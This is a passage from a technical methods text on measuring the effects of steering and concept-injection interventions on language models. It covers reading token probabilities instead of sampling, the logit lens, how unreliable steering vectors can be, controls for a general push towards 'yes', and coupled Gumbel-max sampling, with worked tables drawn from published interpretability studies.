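| T = 0.5 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| T = 1 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 15.1 |
| T = 2 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 20.4 |

Greedy decoding works best with one sample per prompt, T = 1 with ten samples, and T = 2 with a hundred. This is an argument for greedy decoding when the budget allows only one response per prompt and the aim is to show that an effect exists. At high temperatures, the intervention has a smaller effect that varies less between prompts and can be measured precisely with many samples.

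This table alone is not enough to choose the temperature. The effect is 40 points under greedy decoding, 30 at T = 1 and 21 at T = 2, so each column shows how clearly an experiment would reveal a different quantity. The example also covers only one token, and long responses at T = 2 are likely to be garbled. If a claim is about ordinary use, that fixes the temperature and leaves only K to choose.

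### Designs for three aims

The table assumes that the researcher has already chosen the layer, strength and temperature, and uses fresh trials for the final result.

| Aim | Prompts and samples | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Show that an effect exists | For one prompt, about 76 samples per condition to detect a rise from 5% to 20%; for a kind of prompt, many prompts with one or two samples per condition | Compare the two rates for one prompt; use a sign test or paired changes for many |
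| Estimate its average size on prompts of a kind | As many different prompts as possible, with two to five samples per condition, or more if new prompts are expensive | Average the change for each prompt and calculate the standard error across prompts |
| Find which prompts respond | A fixed list with about ten samples per prompt and condition, then up to about 100 for uncertain prompts | Use shrunken rates with intervals, and confirm the selected prompts with new samples |

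## Reading the model's probabilities instead of sampling

When a single token determines whether a response succeeds, an experimenter can read that token's probability directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

To read the probabilities directly, the experimenter fixes the text up to the deciding token, including any opening words of the response, and runs one forward pass with the intervention and one without. Each pass gives either P(yes) or the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", which is the margin m from the earlier examples. If success means the next token is "Yes", P(yes) at T = 1 equals θ, apart from rounding. The same logits give θ at any other temperature.

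Reading the model's probabilities removes the sampling term from the standard error. In the example where an intervention adds 2 logits to five types of prompt, the standard error with 50 prompts was 7.8 points with one sample per condition and 3.0 with ten. Reading the probabilities reduces it to 1.8 points with one forward pass per condition. It also gives the between-prompt variance B and the within-prompt variance W without correction.

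### Detection rates of 0.3% and 39.9%

*Latent Introspection* uses this method for concept injection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. The researchers inject a concept with a steering vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes a first message and a preset reply, then remove the vector. In a second message, they ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and tell it to begin with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no". They fill in "The answer is" themselves and read the probabilities for the next token. They average over nine concepts, each with ten steering vectors trained from different random seeds.

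With a plain prompt, the injection raised P(yes) from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explains how a model could access its earlier internal states and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the injection raised P(yes) from 0.8% to 39.9%.

By the power formula for comparing two rates, detecting the rise from 0.2% to 0.3% would take about 39,000 sampled responses per condition, and detecting the rise to 39.9% would take about 16. Someone who sampled 100 responses per condition with the plain prompt would probably never see a "yes" and might conclude that the injection did nothing.

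An earlier blog post about the experiment, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, gives probabilities for two individual vectors. The last column below is calculated from them.

| Concept | Prompt | P(yes) without and with injection | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Plain | 0.150% → 0.522% | +1.25 |
| Bread | Plain | 0.150% → 0.193% | +0.25 |
| Cat | With document | 0.757% → 53.1% | +5.0 |
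| Bread | With document | 0.757% → 20.2% | +3.5 |

The document makes the effect of the "cat" vector about 140 times as large in percentage points, but only four times as large in logits. The rest of the increase comes from the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at 0.15% and steep around 50%. So the plain prompt weakens the effect and also makes a moderate effect look tiny in percentage points.

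Sampled answers for these two vectors with the document would vary mostly because of sampling noise (W = 0.205, B = 0.027). Two concepts are too few to generalise from, but the example shows how one forward pass per concept can answer a question that would otherwise need many sampled responses.

Rounding still makes very small effects hard to measure. All the margins behind the table are multiples of 0.125, which is the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, a common size for logits. The shift for "bread" with the plain prompt is therefore probably only two rounding steps. Repeating the run would round the same way, so it is better to compute the logits in FP32 or average over many vectors.

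The wording of the prompt also changes the results a great deal, and sampling noise can't explain any of the differences. *Latent Introspection* tests 24 combinations of question and background document, and scores each by the average of P(yes) with an injection and P(no) without one. Scores range from about 50% (chance) for the plain prompt to 84% for one that asks whether some concept "seems particularly salient" and adds meaningless Latin filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document made detection worse, mainly because it raised the false positive rate to 97%.

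### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the step that turns the final layer's activations into logits and applies it to an earlier layer. It gives roughly the probabilities the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

*Latent Introspection* uses the lens to follow P(yes) through Qwen's 64 layers. Although the injection covers layers 21 to 42, the signal appears only around layer 48. The gap between runs with and without an injection is largest at layers 58 to 62, where P(yes) nears 100% with an injection. The signal then falls sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in two much larger models.

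The low output probability therefore doesn't mean that the injection left little trace in the network. The researchers suggest that post-training may teach models to deny unusual abilities, but they did not test this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers some support for the idea. In Gemma3-27B, removing directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0 to 7.3%.

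The decoder uses only the final layer, so a reading at layer 60 is not a success rate. Using the lens also means assuming that middle layers represent tokens much as the final layer does. To allow for differences, the researchers added up the probabilities of several versions of "yes", including the Chinese word. According to vgel.me, the lens can mislead, and P(yes) also rises in the late layers when there is no injection, though by less. A high reading is therefore evidence of detection only if it exceeds the reading at the same layer without an injection.

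### Steering vectors that backfire on some inputs

Studies that score steering by logit differences help test whether sampling causes inconsistent results, because they sample no tokens. If the effect still varies from input to input, the variation must come from the model's computation.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality or attitudes. To make a steering vector for a behaviour, they took the activations for the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted those for the other answer, and averaged over many questions. They then steered the models on new questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the margin in favour of the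 behaviour rose with strength.

The effect of steering varied widely within every dataset. In several, it moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs. In some of the datasets where steering worked poorly, including one on short-sighted choices, the inputs formed two clusters that responded differently.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of all inputs in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

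*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis from the same project, gives more detail for seven ways of writing the training prompts.

| Datasets | Average change in margin | Inputs moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Positive for all seven prompt types | 29% to 43% |
| Six easiest to steer | +2.12 to +3.15 logits | 9.5% to 22.5% |
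| Six hardest to steer | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

Some of these reversals could have been due to chance if success had been judged from one response per condition. Here, every reversal is a real effect on that input, except for shifts small enough to be caused by rounding.

The share of reversals doesn't measure their size, because a drop of 0.05 logits counts as much as a drop of 5. But the reversals can't all be tiny exceptions to a uniform effect. If the shifts followed a bell curve and a third were negative, their standard deviation would be about 2.3 times their average. In the mixed logistic model, σ_v, the variation in the intervention's effect between prompts, would then be more than twice the average effect δ.

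Part of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that some datasets were easier to steer when the target answer was labelled "A", and others when it was "B". Many were also easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". The researchers had balanced the labels when making the vectors, so the vectors were not simply directions for a letter. These format effects explained much of the variance between inputs for some datasets but left most of it unexplained for others.

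Braun and colleagues found that behaviours were easier to steer when the difference in activations between the two answers pointed in a similar direction from question to question. For behaviours that were hard to steer, these differences were scattered, so their average was a poor guide to any single question. They conclude that adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation for those behaviours. This is a correlation across datasets, and it does not show why steering has the opposite effect on a particular input.

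Both models are old and fairly small, and all the questions had two fixed answers. The studies show that steering can be very inconsistent without sampling, but they don't show how much of the inconsistency in longer, sampled responses has the same cause.

### What one token leaves out

In most concept-injection experiments, success depends on more than one token. Besides a "yes" answer, Lindsey's judge required the right concept and a coherent response, and P(yes) measures neither. In the earlier tree, the intervention on later tokens raised the success rate but left P(yes) unchanged, so P(yes) would not show its effect.

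An experimenter can combine exact probabilities with sampling by reading the probability of each opening word from the model, sampling only the continuations, and weighting the success rate after each opening by that opening's probability. In the tree, this removes the variance that comes from the first word, so the same precision takes about 72% fewer samples if the experimenter divides them between the openings in proportion to their probabilities. This works well when one early token strongly affects the result and the experimenter knows which one it is.

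A logit difference can also mislead when neither token is likely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02% and "No" has 0.01%, the difference favours "Yes", but the model will almost always write something else. The two probabilities should add up to nearly one, as they do in the vgel.me table, or the experimenter should include other common openings in the comparison.

Forcing the response to begin with "The answer is" makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to nearly one, but P(yes) then applies only to responses that begin that way. This opening is fairly natural in *Latent Introspection*, because the prompt asks for those words. Forced wording may not be natural in other experiments, as with the rigid answer format that lowered Gemma3-27B's detection rate.

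vgel.me also tried a longer opening, which already claimed that the answer was yes and that the injected thought "seems to be". The probability of "cat" as the next word then reached only about 0.5%, even at the layers where it was highest. With the plain prompt, Qwen would write the "yes" in that opening about once in 200 responses, so even this small figure describes a situation that rarely occurs. Multiplying the probabilities of the forced tokens shows how likely the model was to write an opening by itself, and takes no extra sampling.

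### A general push towards "yes"

An injection could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so a rise in P(yes) might have nothing to do with detection. Reading the probabilities cannot rule this out by itself, but it allows a much more precise comparison with P(yes) on other questions.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read one sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, the logit margin was −3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, and raised the margin on factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average.

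At T = 1, an increase from −3.96 to −0.77 would raise the rate of "yes" answers from 2% to 32%. In a sampled experiment, that would look like a substantial detection rate, even though the model moved just as far towards agreeing that people can breathe underwater.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a 2026 blog post, compares the same two kinds of question in 14 open models from five families. On average, the shift on the detection question exceeded the shift on factual questions by only 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16. But the difference for individual models ranged from −2.83 for Qwen-32B to +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B. With that much variation, an interval for models in general would extend at least one logit either side of the average, so the published interval seems to treat results from the same model as independent. The average near zero is therefore weak evidence that models generally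 lack a detection signal.

The post's more useful finding is that injections tended to move strongly negative margins up and strongly positive ones down. Suppose an injection shrinks every margin by 20%. A margin of −10 then rises by 2, a margin of −4 rises by 0.8, and a margin of +10 falls by 2. This has the same effect on P(yes) as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25. A question with a very confident "no" would move further towards "yes" than the detection question, without any general preference for "yes". This dependence on the starting margin makes the nearly perfect match in Llama 3.1 8B rather surprising, unless its two kinds of question started from similar margins.

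Lindsey had used a control of this kind, injecting concepts while asking Claude unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the rate of "yes" did not rise. *Introspection or entropy?* objects that answer rates can hide a shift in the logits. If an injection adds 3 to every margin, a detection question with a margin of −3 goes from 5% "yes" to 50%. A factual question with a margin of −10 goes from only 0.005% to 0.09%, and a sampled experiment would record no change. The objection is correct, so Lindsey's control rules out a general tendency to say "yes" to obvious falsehoods, but not a uniform shift in the logits toward "yes".

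*Latent Introspection* uses more varied controls. They include 24 questions with obvious answers, six without a clear answer (such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza), and four that people often get wrong (such as whether snakes have eyelids).

| Question | Largest change in P(yes) across documents |
|---|---|
| Detection | 39.1 points |
| Obvious "yes" or "no" | Less than 0.2 points |
| No clear answer | 8.0 points |
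| Often answered wrongly | 25.8 points |

The obvious questions have the same weakness as Lindsey's control. The questions without a clear answer are a better test, because their average P(yes) was near 50% without an injection. A general push of 3.5 logits would raise P(yes) to 97% for any single question near 50%. A shift of at most 8 points is hard to reconcile with a push that large, unless the 50% average came from a mixture of confident yeses and confident noes. The commonly missed questions are more troubling, because with some documents they shifted more than the detection question did.

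vgel.me's control figures allow a rough check in logits. On factual questions, with the explanatory document in the prompt, the "cat" injection raised P(yes) from 0.001% to 0.005%. vgel.me treats this as no significant shift, but it corresponds to about 1.6 logits. So there does seem to be some general movement towards "yes". It is much smaller than the 5 logits on the detection question, even allowing for rounding in the published percentages.

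The same figures are evidence against uniform shrinking as the explanation in Qwen. The "cat" injection moved the detection margin from −4.9 to just above zero, but it moved the margin on the factual questions only from about −11.5 to −9.9, around 14% of the way to zero. Random vectors of the same length raised P(yes) by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concept vectors. The effect in this model therefore depends on both the question and the vector.

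*Introspection or entropy?* also asked models about one concept while injecting a very different one. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question. In the comments, a *Latent Introspection* author replied that the post's injections stayed on while the model answered, which adds noise and can make the concept's name more likely without any detection. This objection doesn't apply to the Llama 3.1 8B result, because those injections covered only the sentence.

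A push towards "yes" cannot produce correct answers in a task where "yes" is not an option. *Latent Introspection* had Qwen choose the injected concept's number from a shuffled list of nine, after the researchers had removed the steering vector. With the explanatory document, the probability of the correct number at layer 62 was 99.7% for "programming" and 95.6% for "truth", but only 0.4% for "cats" and 0.2% for "bread". However, the model also often chose "programming" and "truth" when the researchers had injected another concept. The model detected "cats" about half the time, so P(yes) is a poor guide to whether a model can identify the concept.

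Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of ten sentences contained the injection, and it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the more strongly injected of two sentences up to 83% of the time. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the injection came after roughly the first third of the network, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through. The Llama results show that a small model can use information about where an injection occurred, but the mechanism may differ from the one behind Claude's reports.

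## Running both conditions with the same random numbers

When success depends on many tokens, an experimenter usually has to sample whole responses, but coupled sampling can still remove part of the noise. The experimenter uses the same random numbers to generate responses with and without the intervention, so that luck affects both conditions in the same way.

### The Gumbel-max method

The decoder described earlier looks up one random number on a line from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max method gives every token the same probability as that lookup but works differently. At each step of the response, the decoder

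1. divides every token's logit by the temperature,
2. draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary from a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a long right tail,
3. adds each number to its token's scaled logit, and
4. picks the token with the largest total.

A Gumbel number is g = −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the three-token example at T = 1, suppose the Gumbel numbers are −0.19, 0.67 and 0.37, and the injection raises the logit for "Yes" from 1 to 2.

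| Token | Random number | Total without injection | Total with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | −0.19 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| "Yes" | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The answer changes from "No" to "Yes". With these draws, an injection that added less than 0.14 to "Yes" would have left the answer at "No".

The method samples exactly from the model's distribution. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard proof, but a shorter argument uses waiting times. If g is a Gumbel number, exp(−(z/T + g)) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at a rate of exp(z/T). The token with the largest z/T + g has the shortest wait. The chance that token i comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T), which is the usual formula for its probability.

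If both conditions use the same numbers, the two responses stay identical until the intervention changes which token has the largest total.

### How much noise the shared numbers remove

Suppose success is a one-token "Yes", with probability θ₀ without the intervention and a higher probability θ₁ with it. With shared numbers, every draw that gives "Yes" without the intervention also gives "Yes" with it. The difference between the two outcomes is therefore 1 with probability d = θ₁ − θ₀ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is d(1 − d). With separate numbers, the variance is θ₀(1 − θ₀) + θ₁(1 − θ₁).

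| Success rate without → with | Variance, separate numbers | Variance, shared numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 51% | 0.4999 | 0.0099 | 50 |
| 50% → 55% | 0.4975 | 0.0475 | 10.5 |
| 5% → 20% | 0.2075 | 0.1275 | 1.6 |
| 0% → 20% | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 1 |

Sharing random numbers also cuts the number of samples needed for a given precision by this ratio. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% on one prompt with 80% power takes about 1,560 pairs of responses with separate random numbers and about 150 with shared ones.

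Sharing random numbers helps most when the effect is small. With separate random numbers, the noise depends on the success rates, so it is almost the same for a rise of one point as for a rise of five. With shared random numbers, noise comes only from the responses that the intervention changes, and an intervention with a small effect changes few of them.

As the last row shows, sharing would not have helped with concept injection in Gemma3-27B, which made no false claims without an injection. It could help when comparing two injection strengths. If one-token detection rates were 20% and 25%, sharing would reduce the variance by a factor of 7.

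Sharing removes only sampling noise. In the earlier formula for a paired comparison, it changes the within-prompt term:

SE² = (Var(Δ) + (W₁ + W₀ − 2C)/K) / N

where C is the average covariance between the two conditions' outcomes on the same prompt. In the example with five margins and 50 prompts, sharing lowers the standard error from 7.8 to 6.5 points with one sample per prompt and from 3.0 to 2.7 with ten. The gain is modest because the average effect, 30 points, is large. A negative C would make the noise worse. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of an economic simulation, similarly concludes that sharing seeds helps when the paired outcomes are positively correlated and makes no difference when they are uncorrelated.

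For a single token, reading the probabilities directly gives an even smaller standard error, 1.8 points in the same example. Coupled sampling is therefore mainly useful for longer responses, where the gain is harder to predict.

### When reusing a seed is enough

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, uses the Gumbel-max method in its default sampler, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. With that sampler, running both conditions from the same seed amounts to coupled sampling and needs no extra computation.

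Sharing a seed couples the two conditions less strongly when the decoder looks up one number on a line than when it uses Gumbel-max. Suppose the intervention lowers "No" from 40% to 20% and raises "Yes" and "Perhaps" from 30% to 40% each. With the lookup, a draw of 0.65 can give "Yes" before the change and "Perhaps" after it, even though the intervention didn't favour "Perhaps" over "Yes". This switch can't happen with Gumbel-max, because the totals for "Yes" and "Perhaps" rise by the same amount. Over many draws, the answer stays the same 80% of the time with Gumbel-max, 70% with the lookup and 32% with separate random numbers.

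Counterfactual stability rules out the switch. If a draw gave one token, the same draw can give a different token after the intervention only if the intervention multiplied the new token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which sharing random numbers also made outputs more alike with the lookup method, but less so.

Both runs also have to use the same random numbers for the same tokens at the same step, and sharing a seed doesn't guarantee this with an ordinary random number generator. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the problem in epidemic simulations. Each draw takes the next number in the seed's sequence, so if the program makes one extra draw to check whether a simulated vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number. The two runs then differ even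 if the vaccine has no effect.

In a language-model experiment, the same thing happens if one seed covers a whole list of prompts. A response that is one token longer in one condition shifts the random numbers for every prompt after it. Resetting the seed before each response prevents this. As a more general solution, Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event. For a language model, the label could combine the prompt, the sample number, the position in the response and the token.

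Top-k and top-p sampling can cause a subtler mismatch. If the software sorts the tokens by probability before drawing the random numbers, the same number can go to different tokens in the two conditions. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this by leaving the vocabulary in its original order and giving the excluded tokens a very low logit.

Mismatched random numbers don't bias the results, since each condition still samples from the right distribution, but the comparison loses the reduction in noise. The earlier check with the intervention's strength set to zero can reveal a mismatch. Every response should then match the one from the condition without the intervention, apart from rare differences due to rounding. Different samples of the same prompt still need different seeds.

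### Coupled comparisons of language models

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different language models rather than a model with and without an intervention, but the statistics are the same. They prove that coupling reduces the variance in two cases:

- Every response is one of two single tokens, both models give each token some probability, and the sampler has counterfactual stability.
- Every response is a single token from a larger vocabulary, only one token is correct, the sampler uses Gumbel-max, and the two models' probabilities are close enough. The proof doesn't say how close.

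Neither result covers responses of several tokens. The paper also gives a general formula, in which coupling reduces the variance by twice the covariance between the two scores. It states the formula for a randomly chosen question, but the formula is correct only for a fixed question. Across questions, the formula would count the removal of differences in difficulty as an effect of coupling, although using the same questions already removes them. This error doesn't affect the proof for two possible answers, which treats each question separately.

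The experiments used models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with ten seeds per question. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by 40% for the same error. For some pairs of more similar models, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models, the scores were uncorrelated and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

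Savings are usually smaller than in the best case. Coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs of Qwen models on the computer science questions, 61% on school mathematics and 32% on programming. The programming task is probably the best guide to longer responses, because it required a whole function while the other two asked for only a letter or a number. But it still compared different models, rather than one model with and without an intervention. A weak intervention might change a model's probabilities less than switching to another model does, in which case the gain could be larger.

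### Win rates that depend on the pairing

Coupling doesn't change either condition's average score, but it can change how often one condition's response beats the other's. Some experiments ask a judge to choose the better of two responses and report the share of wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three invented models and two prompts. Each response is either good or bad, and two responses of the same quality tie.

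| Model | Good responses, prompt 1 | Good responses, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate numbers | Win rate, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model A ranks last with separate random numbers and first with shared ones. More samples would not change this, because the rankings come from exact long-run rates.

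The disagreement comes from ties, which are more common with shared random numbers and don't count toward a win rate. When responses are only good or bad, the win rate minus the loss rate is the same under both methods. Counting each tie as half a win would therefore rank the models by average quality under both methods. This isn't guaranteed when quality has more than two levels.

The change was smaller in a test with 500 real user questions and GPT-4o as the judge. With separate random numbers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place, at 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the original model was clearly ahead, at 36.7% to 35.6%.

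Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under the usual method may not be real. That seems too strong, since the usual win rate correctly describes what happens when two models answer independently. But researchers who report win rates in a steering study still need to state which method they used.

### Random numbers behind an existing text

Ravfogel and colleagues use the Gumbel-max method to ask how an existing text would have looked if the model had written it with an intervention. They first need random numbers that would have made the unmodified model write that text. At each position they

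1. draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(z_j), and assign it to the token in the text,
2. draw the totals for all other tokens from Gumbel distributions shifted by their logits and cut off at the winning total, and
3. subtract the logits to recover the random numbers.

They then run the modified model with these numbers. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, and the procedure draws one plausible set at random, so repeating it can give a different rewritten text.

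The researchers tested changes to GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B, two fairly old models. Two of the changes used a method called MEMIT to edit GPT2-XL's weights, one to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and the other to move koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Others steered the activations towards honesty or from male towards female biographies. The last replaced Llama with a version trained to follow instructions. For each change, they had the original model continue the opening words of 500 Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens, then generated the changed model's versions.

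A precise change should leave most of these sentences unchanged, because few are related to its target. The two weight edits came closest, changing 10–15% of the text by edit distance. Of the five random examples the paper prints for each edit, four were unchanged. All 15 examples for the three steered models were different. In one, steering Llama towards honesty changed the family the text gave for a moth.

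These differences show that steering affects unrelated text, but they exaggerate the size of the effect. Once one token changes, the rest of the sentence can differ even if the intervention barely changed the probabilities. If the intervention had only a 2% chance of changing each token, about 40% of 25-token continuations would differ. It would help to compare the edit distances with those between two independent continuations from the original model.

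The researchers also used the edited model to rewrite 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. One sentence said Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, and its rewritten version said Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

The 45.4% is probably higher than the rate for fresh responses. Every original sentence mentioned Paris, so the inferred random numbers tend to make that word more likely. Three of the 13 prompts also contained "Paris".

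In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply the method to student essays. They recover random numbers from an essay, multiply them by a factor β and use them to generate an improved version. A larger β keeps the new version closer to the original. This is useful for teaching, but the result isn't an exact sample from the model. With fresh random numbers, multiplying by β would have the same effect as setting the temperature to β.

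### After two responses diverge

If two responses diverge at an early token, the shared random numbers lose most of their value after that. When one response begins "I don't" and the other "Yes, I", the numbers for the fourth token apply to different points in different sentences. Buffalo and colleagues describe a similar limit in simulations. If a vaccine saves someone who later has children, those children have no counterpart in the run where that person died.

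The remaining noise depends on how soon the responses diverge. Suppose a small effect changes each token with probability q, and the outcomes are independent once the texts differ. In a 100-token response, about 10% of pairs diverge if q is 0.1%, so sharing random numbers removes about 90% of the noise. If q is 2%, about 87% diverge and sharing removes only about 13%. The gain could be larger if the responses diverge late, after the outcome is mostly settled.

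In the earlier tree, where an intervention makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, sharing random numbers still works fairly well. The intervention affects only the choice of first word, so pairs that start with the same word stay identical. Even if outcomes in the other pairs are independent, sharing reduces the variance of the difference from 0.46 to 0.16. An injection that stays on throughout the response, like Lindsey's, can make the texts diverge at many more points.

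*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a coupling that works on whole responses. To apply it to an intervention, a researcher would first sample a response without the intervention and compute the probability of that exact text in both conditions. If the intervention makes the text at least as likely, the same text is used in both conditions. If the intervention makes it only 80% as likely, the same text is used in both with probability 80%. The other 20% of the time, the method draws a new response for the intervention condition from those the intervention made more likely. No other method makes the two responses identical more often.

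Identical responses also reduce the judging needed, since their scores cancel when the two conditions are compared. In tests on updated versions of two small models, Zhang and colleagues could skip 56% and 90% of the scores that remained after removing duplicates. But a strong intervention would leave few identical responses. If it made each token of a 100-token text 5% less likely, the text would be only 0.6% as likely as before.

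### What a response would have been

In coupled sampling, which individual responses an intervention appears to have changed depends on how the decoder links the two conditions. Suppose again that "Yes" has a probability of 50% without the intervention and 55% with it. The decoder could use the same random number u in both conditions, separate numbers, or u in one and 1 − u in the other.

| Random numbers | "No" → "Yes" | "Yes" → "No" | Average effect |
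|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Separate numbers | 27.5% | 22.5% | 5 points |
| Mirrored numbers | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

All three give the same probabilities in each condition. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the responses whether the intervention changed 5% of the answers or 95%. The average effect is 5 points in every case, so an experimenter who wants only the average can choose whichever link gives the least noise.

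For a yes-or-no answer, we only need to assume that an intervention which makes "Yes" more likely never turns a "Yes" into a "No". Only the first row satisfies this assumption. With three or more possible tokens, counterfactual stability isn't enough, because methods other than Gumbel-max also have it.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a theorem. It assumes that each option has a fixed score, that a random number is drawn independently from the same distribution and added to each score, and that the option with the largest total is chosen. Under this assumption, only Gumbel-distributed numbers reproduce a language model's usual probabilities when there are more than two options. The assumption comes from a 1927 theory of human choice, and the researchers acknowledge that they adopt it partly because its use is well established.

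If a decoder uses Gumbel-max with a known seed, an experimenter can rerun it with the intervention and see what the same random numbers produce. The result depends on the decoder as well as the model, because another decoder could sample correctly from the same model and give a different answer. In the three-token example, 30% of the "No" answers become "Yes" when the two conditions share Gumbel numbers, but 47% do when they use separate numbers.
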